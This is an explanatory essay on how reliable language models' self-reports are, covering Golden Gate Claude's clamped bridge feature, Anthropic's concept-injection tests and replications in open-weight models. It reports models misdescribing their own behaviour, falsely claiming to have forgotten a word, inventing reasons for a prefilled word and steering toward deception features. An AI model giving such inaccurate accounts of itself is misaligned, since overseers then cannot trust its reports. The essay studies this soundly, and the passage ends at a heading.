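# Golden Gate Claude and the reliability of what language models say about themselves

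## Golden Gate Claude and what its claim to be the bridge shows

Golden Gate Claude was an altered version of Claude 3 Sonnet, a large language model from the AI company Anthropic. The public could talk to it for about 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to San Francisco's Golden Gate Bridge, and they held that pattern at a very high level while the model ran. Without being told to, the altered model brought the bridge into almost every answer, and in Anthropic's experiments it described itself as the bridge.

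Language models often make statements about themselves, called self-reports, such as what they are, what they know, and why they gave an answer. Relying on self-reports would be convenient, because the alternative is to work out what a model is doing from an enormous mass of numbers. Golden Gate Claude is a useful place to start because the researchers knew exactly what they had changed inside the model, so anyone could compare that change with what the model then wrote about itself.

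### How Anthropic turned up one concept

Most language models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and write their answers one token at a time. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. Anything someone adds to the residual stream at a middle layer therefore reaches all the later layers and, through them, affects the words the model writes.

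Each of these numbers, the model's activations, means little on its own because it helps represent many concepts. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the Anthropic paper behind the episode, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) instead looked for directions in the space of activations. They assumed that a model represents a concept as a direction, called a feature, so the distance along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to each other, but many more at nearly right angles. A model can therefore hold far more features than it has dimensions, though the features interfere with each other somewhat.

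To find the features, the team trained a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. Its first half takes in the residual stream and computes a value for each of several million candidate features, setting negative values to zero. Its second half multiplies each value by that feature's direction and adds the results to approximate the original residual stream. Training reduces both the error in this approximation and the sum of the feature values. Penalizing the sum makes the autoencoder sparse, because it can keep the sum low only by leaving nearly all features at zero for any given token.

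Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. About 65% of the 34 million features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

The bridge feature's highest values fell almost entirely on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, with weaker ones on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. It also responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. To find out whether the feature also affects the model's behavior, the team had to change its value.

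Their method was clamping, which means holding one feature at a chosen value. Write the residual stream at some token as x, the feature's current value as f, its direction as d (a vector of length 1) and the chosen value as c. The autoencoder splits x into a sum of features, each multiplied by its direction, plus a constant and a leftover that it failed to rebuild. Replacing f by c in that sum, and leaving all the rest alone, gives a new residual stream:

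x′ = x + (c − f)d

Suppose a toy stream has three numbers, x = (1, 2, 3), and the bridge direction is d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The feature's value f is 0.5, and its highest value in ordinary text is 2. Clamping it to ten times that maximum means c = 20. The clamp therefore adds 19.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (11.7, 15.6, 0), and the new stream is (12.7, 17.6, 3). On another token, where the text is about the bridge and f is already 2, the clamp adds only 18 times d. The feature's value in the sum is 20 in both cases, so it no longer depends on what the text is about.

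Templeton and colleagues report setting the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation at every token position. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. They suspected that they needed values outside the normal range because they were changing only one feature, whereas ordinary text about the bridge would activate a group of related features.

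### What the model answered

When asked "what is your physical form?", the unaltered model gave answers like "I have no physical form, I am an AI model", according to Anthropic's summary of the research. With the bridge feature clamped, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and said its physical form was "the iconic bridge itself".

Anthropic released the public version in the same week as the paper. When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic stressed that it had not asked the model to play a part, added hidden instructions to the conversation or retrained the model on new data. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison recorded its recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels, in which the cook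 wipes away the fog and pours the chocolate over the bridge.

Golden Gate Claude claimed to be the bridge less consistently than the retellings suggest. A conversation saved by the user riceissa (2024), in *golden gate claude, round 1*, opens with a welcome to the bridge, but when asked "who are you?" the model replied that it was Claude, an artificial intelligence created by Anthropic, without a physical form. When riceissa asked why it was obsessed with the bridge, it answered, "I don't have any particular obsession or fixation on the bridge." Asked why it kept mentioning the bridge, it denied doing so and added that its first message had not mentioned the bridge but had "only described views of the iconic bridge". The model had identified itself correctly, but it misdescribed its own behaviour even though the evidence was a few lines earlier in the conversation.

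Another user asked for an apple pie recipe that left the bridge out. Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* recounts that the model gave a few steps and then wrote that after 30 minutes of baking "the iconic orange bridge will come into view". After a paragraph break, it wrote "Whoops, let me start over…" and then said it had no valid way to picture making an apple pie without the bridge. The model noticed something was wrong only after it had written the sentence. Jack Lindsey, an Anthropic researcher who had led steering experiments for the 2024 paper, wondered whether a model that can recognise its own odd output could also detect the odd internal state behind it. According to Transformer, the demo partly inspired his later study.

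*Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes a case that may be more instructive about self-reports than the bridge. The researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do on request because the word remains in the text it is processing. The unaltered model still claimed to have forgotten it. The researchers found that one of the features active just before that answer responds to internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped this feature to twice its maximum, the model produced the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping a different feature, for openness and honesty, had a similar effect.

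Steering made this self-report true, whereas it had made the bridge report false. But the model could not forget the word whether or not the feature was clamped, so steering changed only what the model said about it. Templeton and colleagues present the result as a way of detecting and correcting deception, and it may be one. It also means that a self-description can become correct because the answer is more or less candid or conflicted, without any improvement in whatever access the model has to its own workings.

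### Four conditions for a report to count

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), first published in 2025 on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, provides stricter terms for describing these cases. Lindsey placed known concepts into models' activations and asked the models whether they noticed. He first set out four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to demonstrate what he calls introspective awareness. The description must be accurate. It must be grounded, meaning that it causally depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The state's influence on the description must be internal, which rules out a model that works out its state by reading what it has already written. Finally, the description must derive from a metacognitive representation, meaning that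 the model registered internally that it was in this state before or while describing it.

The claim "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" is inaccurate, but it does better on some of the other three criteria than its absurdity suggests.

On the question of grounding, the answer depended on something inside the model, since it changed when Anthropic changed the feature. But it described the model's physical form, which had not changed. A generous reader could take it as a garbled report of the feature itself, something like "the bridge is all over my processing at the moment", which would make it roughly accurate as well as causally dependent. The pretzel recipe counts against this reading. The same clamp put the bridge into recipes, love stories and budgeting advice, none of which report on anything, and the answer about physical form needs no further explanation than they do. An engineer who knew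 about the clamp could treat the answer as a symptom of it, but that would not make the answer a report.

Even if the clamped model had written something true, such as "I keep thinking about the bridge", the clamp might have produced those words simply by making talk of the bridge likely. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses Morris and Plunkett's term "causal bypassing" for the general problem that an intervention can cause an accurate self-report by a route that does not pass through the state being reported.

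The bridge claim meets the internality criterion, at least when it comes in the first reply of a conversation, because the model had no earlier output from which to infer that it was a bridge. The apple-pie "Whoops" was a fair comment on what had gone wrong, but it fails the criterion because it came after the sentence that revealed the problem. Lindsey describes almost exactly this case, in which a model steered to obsess about a concept may recognise its obsession after a few sentences. That recognition does not count, because anyone reading those sentences could have drawn the same conclusion. The conversation with riceissa suggests that models are unreliable even when judging themselves from their own output, since the model there had its earlier messages available and still denied what they contained.

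The fourth criterion is the hardest to apply. Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that drive it to say "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it add "love". The finished sentence is true, but the model need not have recognised its state before the word appeared. The bridge claim can be explained in the same way, since the question prompts the model to begin "I am" or "my physical form is" and the clamp supplies the rest. Claude 3 Sonnet may also have represented, somewhere, the fact that the bridge was crowding out everything else, but the published answers give no sign of it. Lindsey concedes that his own experiments do not directly demonstrate such representations either. He looks for indirect evidence by asking questions that the model could not answer just by being pushed towards the injected concept, such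 as whether it notices any unexpected thought. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) still uses much the same conditions, requiring a report to be grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the internal change into an answer.

The ordinary answer, "I am an AI model", should be examined in the same way. It is true, but a model can give it without examining itself. Lindsey's example of an accurate but ungrounded report is a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because its training taught it to, without inspecting its architecture. Similarly, a person can state their blood group correctly without having tested their blood.

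Templeton and colleagues found a feature that appears to represent dialogue and the notion of an assistant, and clamped it to minus two times its maximum. When asked "Who are you?", the model then answered "I am a person who is here to help you." The network itself was the same, so its usual answer seems to depend at least partly on a representation of the role it plays in conversation. They also looked at which features became active when a user asked the model about itself. These included features for robots, for ghosts and souls, for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity, and for people who say they are fine without meaning it. The team warned against reading much into the list, but took it to suggest that the model's picture of its assistant character draws on common tropes about AI.

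Golden Gate Claude's claim to be the bridge suggests that the truth of the normal answer, "I am an AI model," is not evidence that the model learned it by examining itself. The claim does not prove that the normal answer lacks all grounding. A thermometer misreads the room when a flame is held to it, but it may have been working properly before. How the model arrives at its answer matters when its state is unusual. "I don't have any particular obsession" is a reasonable thing for an AI assistant to have learned to write, and it is probably true most of the time, but the model still wrote it after Anthropic had given it an obsession.

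### Why the demo was not a test, and what is left of it

One can fairly object that Golden Gate Claude was not an experiment on introspection. Anthropic released it to show people what its interpretability research could do. The famous question was about the model's physical form, and therefore about its identity. A model could answer that question wrongly and still notice that something was off. Clamping the feature at ten times its normal maximum might also have suppressed any ability the model had to notice this.

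The transcripts are also a poor sample because people shared the funny ones. In an extreme case, UCSF Neuro AI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* selected examples from personal chats and the social network X, framed them as a neurologist's interview with a dementia patient, and asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, for a diagnosis. Claude 3 Opus reported confabulation, perseveration and lack of insight. Given the framing, a diagnosis like this seems almost inevitable. Nobody in these accounts counted how often the model claimed to be the bridge or asked an unaltered copy the same questions.

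The objection succeeds against any claim about what Claude 3 Sonnet could or could not detect in itself. But one good example is enough to show that altering a single feature, without changing the prompt or the model's weights, can produce a fluent first-person statement that is false and gives the reader no warning. Selection does not weaken this claim, because it does not depend on how often this happens.

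The model can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for addition and showed the model a short program that multiplies 1 by 2. The model gave the output as 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. Someone who asked for an explanation in order to catch the error would have received one consistent with it.

Later work has added the controls that the demo lacked, at least for one kind of self-report. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) used a prompt meant to direct a model's processing at itself, and steered features related to deception. The model reported subjective experience in 96% of trials with those features suppressed and in 16% with them amplified. Under three control prompts, it made no such reports in either condition. The results show that first-person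 reports can change greatly when a few features are adjusted, but they don't show which of the two rates is closer to the truth about the model, if either is.

Golden Gate Claude's claim to be the bridge was unlikely to fool anyone, because people know that a computer program is not a bridge. In riceissa's transcript, Anthropic also repeatedly warns users in a notice not to expect "reasonable" responses. Both safeguards came from outside the model, and users had neither when the unaltered Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to have forgotten a word.

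## Anthropic's 2025 test of whether models notice injected concepts

In 2025 Lindsey tested nine Claude models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, the model used for Golden Gate Claude. He added a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. On control trials he asked the same question without adding a concept. Because he knew the right answer on every trial, he could count correct reports, misses and false positives.

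### How to inject a word

An injection needs a vector that stands for the concept. For each of 50 words, such as "dust", "bread" and "secrecy", Lindsey asked the model to tell him about the word and recorded its residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He did the same for 100 other words, took the average and subtracted it. The subtraction removes whatever all these prompts have in common, such as the fact that a user wants information and a reply is due. What remains is roughly what the particular word contributes. If a(w) stands for the activations recorded for the word w, and m for the average over the 100 other words, the concept vector is

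v = a(w) − m

During a trial he multiplied this vector by a strength α and added it to the residual stream x at the same layer:

x′ = x + αv

The toy stream again has three numbers. If "bread" gives a(w) = (4, 1, 2) and the average is m = (3, 1, 0), then v = (1, 0, 2). With α = 2, the injection adds (2, 0, 4), so a stream of (1, 2, 3) becomes (3, 2, 7). Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8, at layers spread throughout each model.

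An injection adds the same vector at every token it touches, whereas the bridge clamp added less where the feature was already active. An injection at strength 2 adds twice the difference that a word makes to the model's activations when a user asks about it, while Anthropic held the bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value. These scales can't be converted directly because one measures a whole vector and the other a single feature, but the clamp probably pushed the model's activations further from those that ordinary text produces.

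### The question and the marking

In the prompt, the user claims to be an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, and says that 50% of trials will include an injection. The model's reply, "Ok", was written by Lindsey. The user then begins the first trial, asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?", and tells the model to name the topic if it does. The injection starts just before the line that opens the trial and continues while the model writes its answer.

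Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, report an injected thought, name the right concept, and not name the concept before reporting the thought. The last requirement ensures that the model detected the concept internally rather than by reading its own answer.

Injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to say "bread", but there is no obvious reason it should make the model more likely to say "yes", so a "yes" suggests that the model registered the concept as out of place. The researcher told VentureBeat that it was striking that the model has "this one step of meta".

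The marking was less strict than this reasoning requires. Lindsey gave the marker examples of acceptable answers, including "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the injected word. A model could write that sentence without noticing anything until the injection supplied the last word. Such an answer is weaker evidence than a plain "yes" followed by the correct name.

### What the models answered

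When nothing was injected, Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected no injected thought and that its processing felt normal. When "dust" was injected at strength 2, it wrote that a sense of dust felt "artificially prominent in my processing". When "poetry" was injected, it questioned whether it had detected an injection or had just become more sensitive because it was expecting one.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at their best layer and strength. In Opus 4.1, that layer is about two-thirds of the way through the model, and strengths 2 and 4 worked about equally well. None of the production models (the versions Anthropic released to customers) reported an injected thought in 100 control trials. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) described the models as answering questions about their internal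 states "with surprising accuracy", which is generous given that even the best models failed about 80% of trials under the most favourable conditions.

The 20% rate comes from ten successes in 50 trials, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. Choosing the best of many layers and strengths also tends to overstate the rate, because the best result may be partly luck. However, Lindsey got 18% in another 50 trials with a slightly different prompt.

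He wrote that second prompt to test another explanation, that the injection might make the model more likely to talk about dust and saying "yes, I detect a thought" might just be the easiest way to bring it up. The new prompt invited the model to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could talk about dust even after answering "no". If this explanation accounted for the original successes, many of them should have disappeared under the new prompt, but they did not.

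Injections might also push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose correct answer is no. Half were about general facts, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and half were about the model, such as whether it gets tired. The model did not answer "yes" more often. This is good evidence against a large general bias towards "yes", but weaker evidence against a small one. A model is very unlikely to say that humans can breathe underwater, and a bias too small to change that answer might still change the answer to a question for which the prompt gives even odds.

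Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without telling it that he might inject a concept. Injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42% of 50 trials, but only two answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept. In one of them, with "amphitheaters" injected, it described architectural spaces layered within its processing. The increase could mean that the model noticed a disturbance it could not name, or that injection made it more likely to say yes to a vague question.

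Lindsey's tests with other vectors also separate noticing from naming. Random vectors, scaled to the size of a concept vector at strength 8, led Opus 4.1 to report a thought in 9 of 100 trials. Concept vectors with their signs reversed worked about as well as the originals once he raised the strength to 4. In both cases the model named words with no clear pattern, including "mirror", "home" and "Pennsylvania". He suspects it made up the names, though it may have been right that something was there. The model can therefore notice arbitrary changes, but it notices meaningful concepts more readily. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that success in detecting tampering reflects generic anomaly detection, which would also pick up odd inputs.

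Post-training made a large difference. Base models, which have had only pretraining, reported injected thoughts fairly often when there were none, and none of them did better on injection trials than on controls. Lindsey also tested unreleased "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic trains to avoid refusals, with less emphasis on harmlessness and honesty. Some of these produced many false positives, and the helpful-only Opus 4 most often claimed to be thinking of an apple or an elephant. The production models may therefore avoid false positives partly because training made them reluctant to claim mental states, and partly because they can tell the trials apart. Reluctance can explain why Opus 4.1 rarely answers "yes", but not why it named the right word in a fifth of injection trials.

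Anthropic had not trained the models for this task, which the researcher told Transformer was "the interesting thing." He added that there was no clear trend line. Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, but among the remaining models success did not closely follow general ability.

### Turning Opus 4.1 into Golden Gate Claude

Comparing Golden Gate Claude directly with the Opus models of 2025 proves little because they differ in so many ways. Golden Gate Claude was an older model under a heavy clamp, and nobody had told it that its activations might have changed, while the Opus models received milder injections and a prompt describing exactly what to look for. Several of Lindsey's trials are more informative because they change one of these conditions while keeping the model the same.

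At high injection strengths, Opus 4.1 behaved like Golden Gate Claude, becoming absorbed in the concept and no longer reporting it. With "vegetables" injected, it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me", which does not answer the question. With "dust", it described "a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as though it could see one. Lindsey calls this "brain damage". At the highest strengths the text often became garbled, much as Claude 3 Sonnet's did under extreme clamping.

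Removing the explanation hurt performance similarly, with only two suggestive answers in 50. A model that can sometimes report a change described to it in advance will usually not mention the change unprompted. Golden Gate Claude's silence is therefore poor evidence that Claude 3 Sonnet lacked any such ability, though Claude 3 Sonnet also did worse than the two Opus models when Lindsey gave it the full prompt.

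Some failures at moderate strengths also resemble Golden Gate Claude's denials of its fixation. With "ocean" injected, the model answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a later layer, the model first denied any injected thought, wrote that its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and then remarked that this was odd. As in the apple pie example, it noticed only after writing the word, so the answer counts as a failure under the marking rules. In successful answers, the model reports noticing a thought before it names the concept, which is the most important difference from the bridge transcripts. A reader could not tell from the opening words of such an answer that a concept had been injected, let alone which one.

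### Thoughts, text and a word put in the model's mouth

Lindsey derived his vectors from prompts that contain the words, so an injection might make the model misread its input, as if the word "bread" had appeared in the text. To check, he showed models an ordinary sentence and injected the vector for an unrelated word over its tokens. In one version he asked what word came to mind when the model read the sentence, and in another he asked the model to copy the sentence exactly. A grader matched the word that came to mind against a list of ten, so the chance level was 10%. All the models got both answers right at rates well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best.

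The injection had evidently not overwritten the sentence, which answers the worry about misreading. But this is little evidence that the model noticed the injection, since a model pushed towards "bread" could say "bread" without recognising anything. Lindsey finds the result unsurprising, because transformers contain attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier tokens, and different heads could fetch the written words and the injected concept. The result was also fragile, since the Opus models did considerably worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

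His third experiment bears more directly on self-reports. A user with the right access can write the start of a model's reply, a technique called prefilling, and the model will continue as if it had written those words. Lindsey asked models what word came to mind when they read a sentence, prefilled a random word as the answer, and then asked whether they had meant to say it or it was an accident. The models normally answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

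A model could reach that verdict by rereading the sentence and judging that "bread" is an unlikely response, or by using what it had computed earlier, while preparing to answer. To tell these apart, Lindsey injected "bread" over the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled word. Opus 4.1 then often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason why it had come to mind. In one of the two examples he shows, it stated the reason confidently. In the other, it seemed to find its own explanation bizarre and backed away from it.

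Lindsey added two controls. In one, he injected a random word over the sentence and found that the effect depended on the injected word matching the prefilled one. In the other, he injected the matching word later, over the question about whether the model had meant the prefilled word, and found no similar effect. The model's answer therefore draws on a record of what it was about to say. The effect was strongest in a layer slightly past the middle of Opus 4.1, a different layer from the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts, so Lindsey infers that different kinds of introspection use different mechanisms.

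The answer "I meant to say that" was false about what had happened, because the experimenter had written the word "bread". It was accurate, in a sense, about the altered activations, which did contain something like a plan to say the word. So a self-report can depend on the right internal state and still mislead if something has tampered with that state. The model's invented reason for saying "bread" is worse, because it describes a train of thought that never took place, and the model states it as confidently as the answer itself.

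### What a "yes" is worth

The detection figures can be used to estimate how much evidence an answer from Opus 4.1 provides. The model gave no false positives in 100 trials, so its true false-positive rate is below about 3%, with 95% confidence. If the rate were 3%, the chance of no false positives in 100 trials would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5%.

In 1,000 trials, half of them with an injection, a 20% success rate would yield 100 correct reports from the 500 injection trials. The 500 control trials would yield at most about 15 false reports, so a "yes" would be right at least about 87% of the time. A "no" is much less informative. The model would miss 400 injections and answer "no" on nearly all of the 500 control trials, so a "no" would lower the probability of an injection only from 50% to about 44%.

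If only 1% of trials have an injection, then in 10,000 trials the model correctly reports 20 of the 100 injections and falsely reports one in up to 297 of the 9,900 control trials. The guaranteed probability that a "yes" is correct drops to about 6%. The true probability could be far higher, since the real false-positive rate may be close to zero, but 100 control trials are too few to show that. Guaranteeing 90% at this injection rate would take more than 13,000 control trials without a false positive. A "no" lowers the probability of an injection from 1% to about 0.8%.

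All these figures apply only to the best layer and injection strength, which someone who does not know what has happened inside a model cannot choose. They also count an answer as a "yes" only if it named the right concept. If the model sometimes noticed an injection but misnamed it, a bare "yes" is somewhat stronger evidence of an injection than the calculation suggests, and a bare "no" is slightly stronger evidence against one. The prompt also gave even odds of an injection, and a model that expects injections to be rare might answer differently.

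### Limits, and the models since

Lindsey regards the ability as highly unreliable and lists further reasons for caution. He used only one or a few prompts per experiment. His vectors may mean something to the model beyond the word he intended. The Claude models differ in many respects at once, so it is unclear why the Opus models performed best. He can confirm that a model detected and named the concept, but not the rest of its answer, such as a claim that the thought felt intrusive or sudden, which the prompt may have encouraged.

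The experiments also don't establish how models detect injected concepts, and Lindsey notes that many mechanisms would fit the results. The most mundane one he speculates about is a set of narrow circuits that each support one kind of report and may reuse machinery that serves another purpose. No model encounters concept injection in training, so whatever detects it must have developed for some other use. It is unknown how well it would work on an unusual state that arises without injection.

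In a last experiment he asked models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The word's vector showed up more strongly in their activations than when he told them not to think about it, though even then it was often above its usual level. Anthropic returned to this kind of control in July 2026, in work on J-space, its name for a set of internal representations that it describes as "positioned to influence what Claude might say". Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) describes how researchers told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while it copied an unrelated sentence. Anthropic concluded that Claude can activate concepts in J-space that have nothing to do with its output. This bears on whether a model can direct its internal states, rather than whether it notices a change that someone else has made.

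Lindsey finished his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 20% figure applies to models that are now more than a year old. Outsiders cannot rerun the test on newer Claude models because it requires access to a model's activations. In December 2026, *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviewed a year of concept-injection research and called the results "fairly messy". Shiller found similar behaviour in open-weight models that he could explain largely without introspection, and concluded that researchers with special access now have to show that their own models are different.

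## Replications in other models and explanations without introspection

Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated the test on open-weight models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Several of these models also report injected concepts, so the effect is not unique to Claude. Researchers disagree about what produces the reports and whether it counts as introspection.

### A push towards "yes"

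Lindsey's unrelated questions showed no general bias towards "yes" in Opus 4.1, but he counted answers, and a model can move closer to a different answer without giving it. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score called a logit. If d is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", and the model must choose between the two, then

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose that, without an injection, d is −12 when the model is asked whether humans can breathe underwater and −5 when it is asked about an injected thought. The model will almost never say "yes" to either question. If an injection adds 4 to both values, the probability of "yes" rises to only 0.03% for the underwater question but to 27% for the question about the injected thought. Counting the answers would then show a 27% detection rate and no apparent general bias toward "yes", even though the injection raised d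 by the same amount for both questions.

According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Victor Godet found that injection shifted Mistral-22B's logits about as much for the introspection question as for questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" But he later found that the model could still detect injections at above-chance rates in a task without yes-or-no answers.

Larger models behave differently. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 20 unrelated questions, with 750 injection trials per question for each model. On questions the models normally answered "no", injection mostly moved the logits further towards "no".

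A bias did appear when the injection prompt kept its wording and only the thing it asked about changed. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen agreed that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. Its detection rate for real injections at that layer averaged 54%. In another control, Qwen read a conversation between a researcher and a different model and judged whether the other model had received an injection. It had no evidence either way, yet for many injection layers it said "yes" about as often as it did for itself. Qwen's reports about itself at those layers are probably weak evidence of introspection.

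At other layers, Qwen reported injections far more often when asked about itself than when given a long third-person prompt. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They became less confident after they rewrote the third-person prompt to be about Qwen and got similarly low rates. The prompt's length had apparently caused much of the gap.

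A bias towards "yes" therefore explains some of the reports, but evidence from inside a model suggests that it does not explain all of them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which Lindsey co-wrote, reports experiments mainly on Gemma 3 27B. When the researchers returned the 200 features that most strongly promoted "yes" to the values they have without an injection, detection hardly changed. They also steered the model with the difference between two concepts, in both directions. If detection came from pushing the model along a single "yes" direction, at most one of the two opposite vectors should trigger it, but both did for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

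### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model both reported an injection and named the concept. Lederman and Mahowald scored the two separately, using 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of usable answers but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. For Llama the ranges were 4% to 32% and 1% to 13%. Neither model gave a false positive, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%.

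When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. This seems to be close to its default word, since it gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to name a word. Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", at 21%, which is harder to explain because Llama rarely offers that word unprompted. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be concrete and pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald found no relation between the wrong guesses and the injected concepts, whereas a model that partly grasped the concept should make related mistakes, such as "snow" for "avalanches".

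Their other experiments also separate detecting an injection from naming the concept. When they replaced the model's scripted reply in the original prompt, "Ok", with the concept itself ("Bread."), correct naming improved more than detection did at every layer. When they stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less, especially for injections at later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into an answer, while right ones could take more than 40. Qwen seems to detect that something is unusual, guess at the concept, and sometimes reach the right word because the continuing injection steers it toward that word.

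If so, the name in a successful report is less informative than the "yes", although an outsider would be more impressed by "yes, and it's about bread" than by "yes" alone.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, offer the best evidence that some information about an injected concept reaches a model's answers. They used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and injected a concept only while it processed an opening exchange whose text they had fixed in advance. When processing later tokens, the model could still draw on what it had stored for that exchange, so a trace of the injection remained after they switched it off. They then gave the model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked for the number of the injected one. Because the answer was a number, simply being more likely to say a word such as "bread" would not help the model choose correctly.

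By reading the model's preferences at a late layer, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues recovered 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9), under the best of 24 prompts. The model almost always identified "programming" and usually "death" and "truth", but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that the trace of an injection can persist and affect later answers even if the mechanism that detects injections has no access to it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and one of their results fits it. The prompt that gave the most information about which concept was injected was one under which the model did no better than chance at detecting whether there had been an injection.

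### Strange prompts and strange activations

Singh and colleagues grant that models detect something and ask what they detect. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means that the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone could not supply. The second is second-order computation, which means that the model must represent something about one of its own states rather than merely be affected by it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on the right internal quantity, but the rule would only react to that quantity, without representing what triggered it.

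Singh and colleagues also applied the privileged-access condition to a different kind of experiment, in which Li Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to the model's own activations, showed the model labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Success seemed to show that the model could read its own activations. But when Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input before any layer had processed it, the classifiers did at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B. When they derived the labels from a direction in the activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. The model could therefore have been sorting the original sentences by topic instead of reading its activations.

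They found the same weakness in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a remembered fact (the capital of France is Paris) or a false claim in the prompt (it is Rome). A classifier given only the two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", predicted the strength of the false claim in Llama 3 70B with 54% accuracy. The model itself was 39% accurate, and chance was 33%.

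Concept injection satisfies privileged access by design, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. But all of Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, which are roughly a written counterpart of Golden Gate Claude. These trials leave the activations unchanged, but the prompt opens with lines telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must relate everything to it.

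Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 11% of real injection trials, 49% of gaslight trials and none of the ordinary control trials. The researchers then added "prompt manipulation" as a possible answer. With one version of the new prompt, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as prompt manipulation.

These results are weaker evidence against introspection than they may seem. When the model could choose only between an injected thought and nothing, "injected thought" may have been the closest available description of a bizarre prompt. A prompt also changes a model's activations, so, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out, a model could detect the change and be wrong about where it came from. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine monitor might not identify the source of what it detects. Llama 3.1 70B could also tell the difference to some extent,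 since it claimed an injection in only 17% of gaslight trials.

The Gemma result is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on such reports. A false-positive rate of zero on plain control trials is weak evidence that the reports are reliable in conversations that are odd for other reasons. If gaslight prompts and injections were equally common, a report of an injected thought from Gemma would be more than four times as likely to follow a gaslight prompt as an injection. In ordinary use, odd prompts are surely far more common than injections.

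### Reports that go round the state

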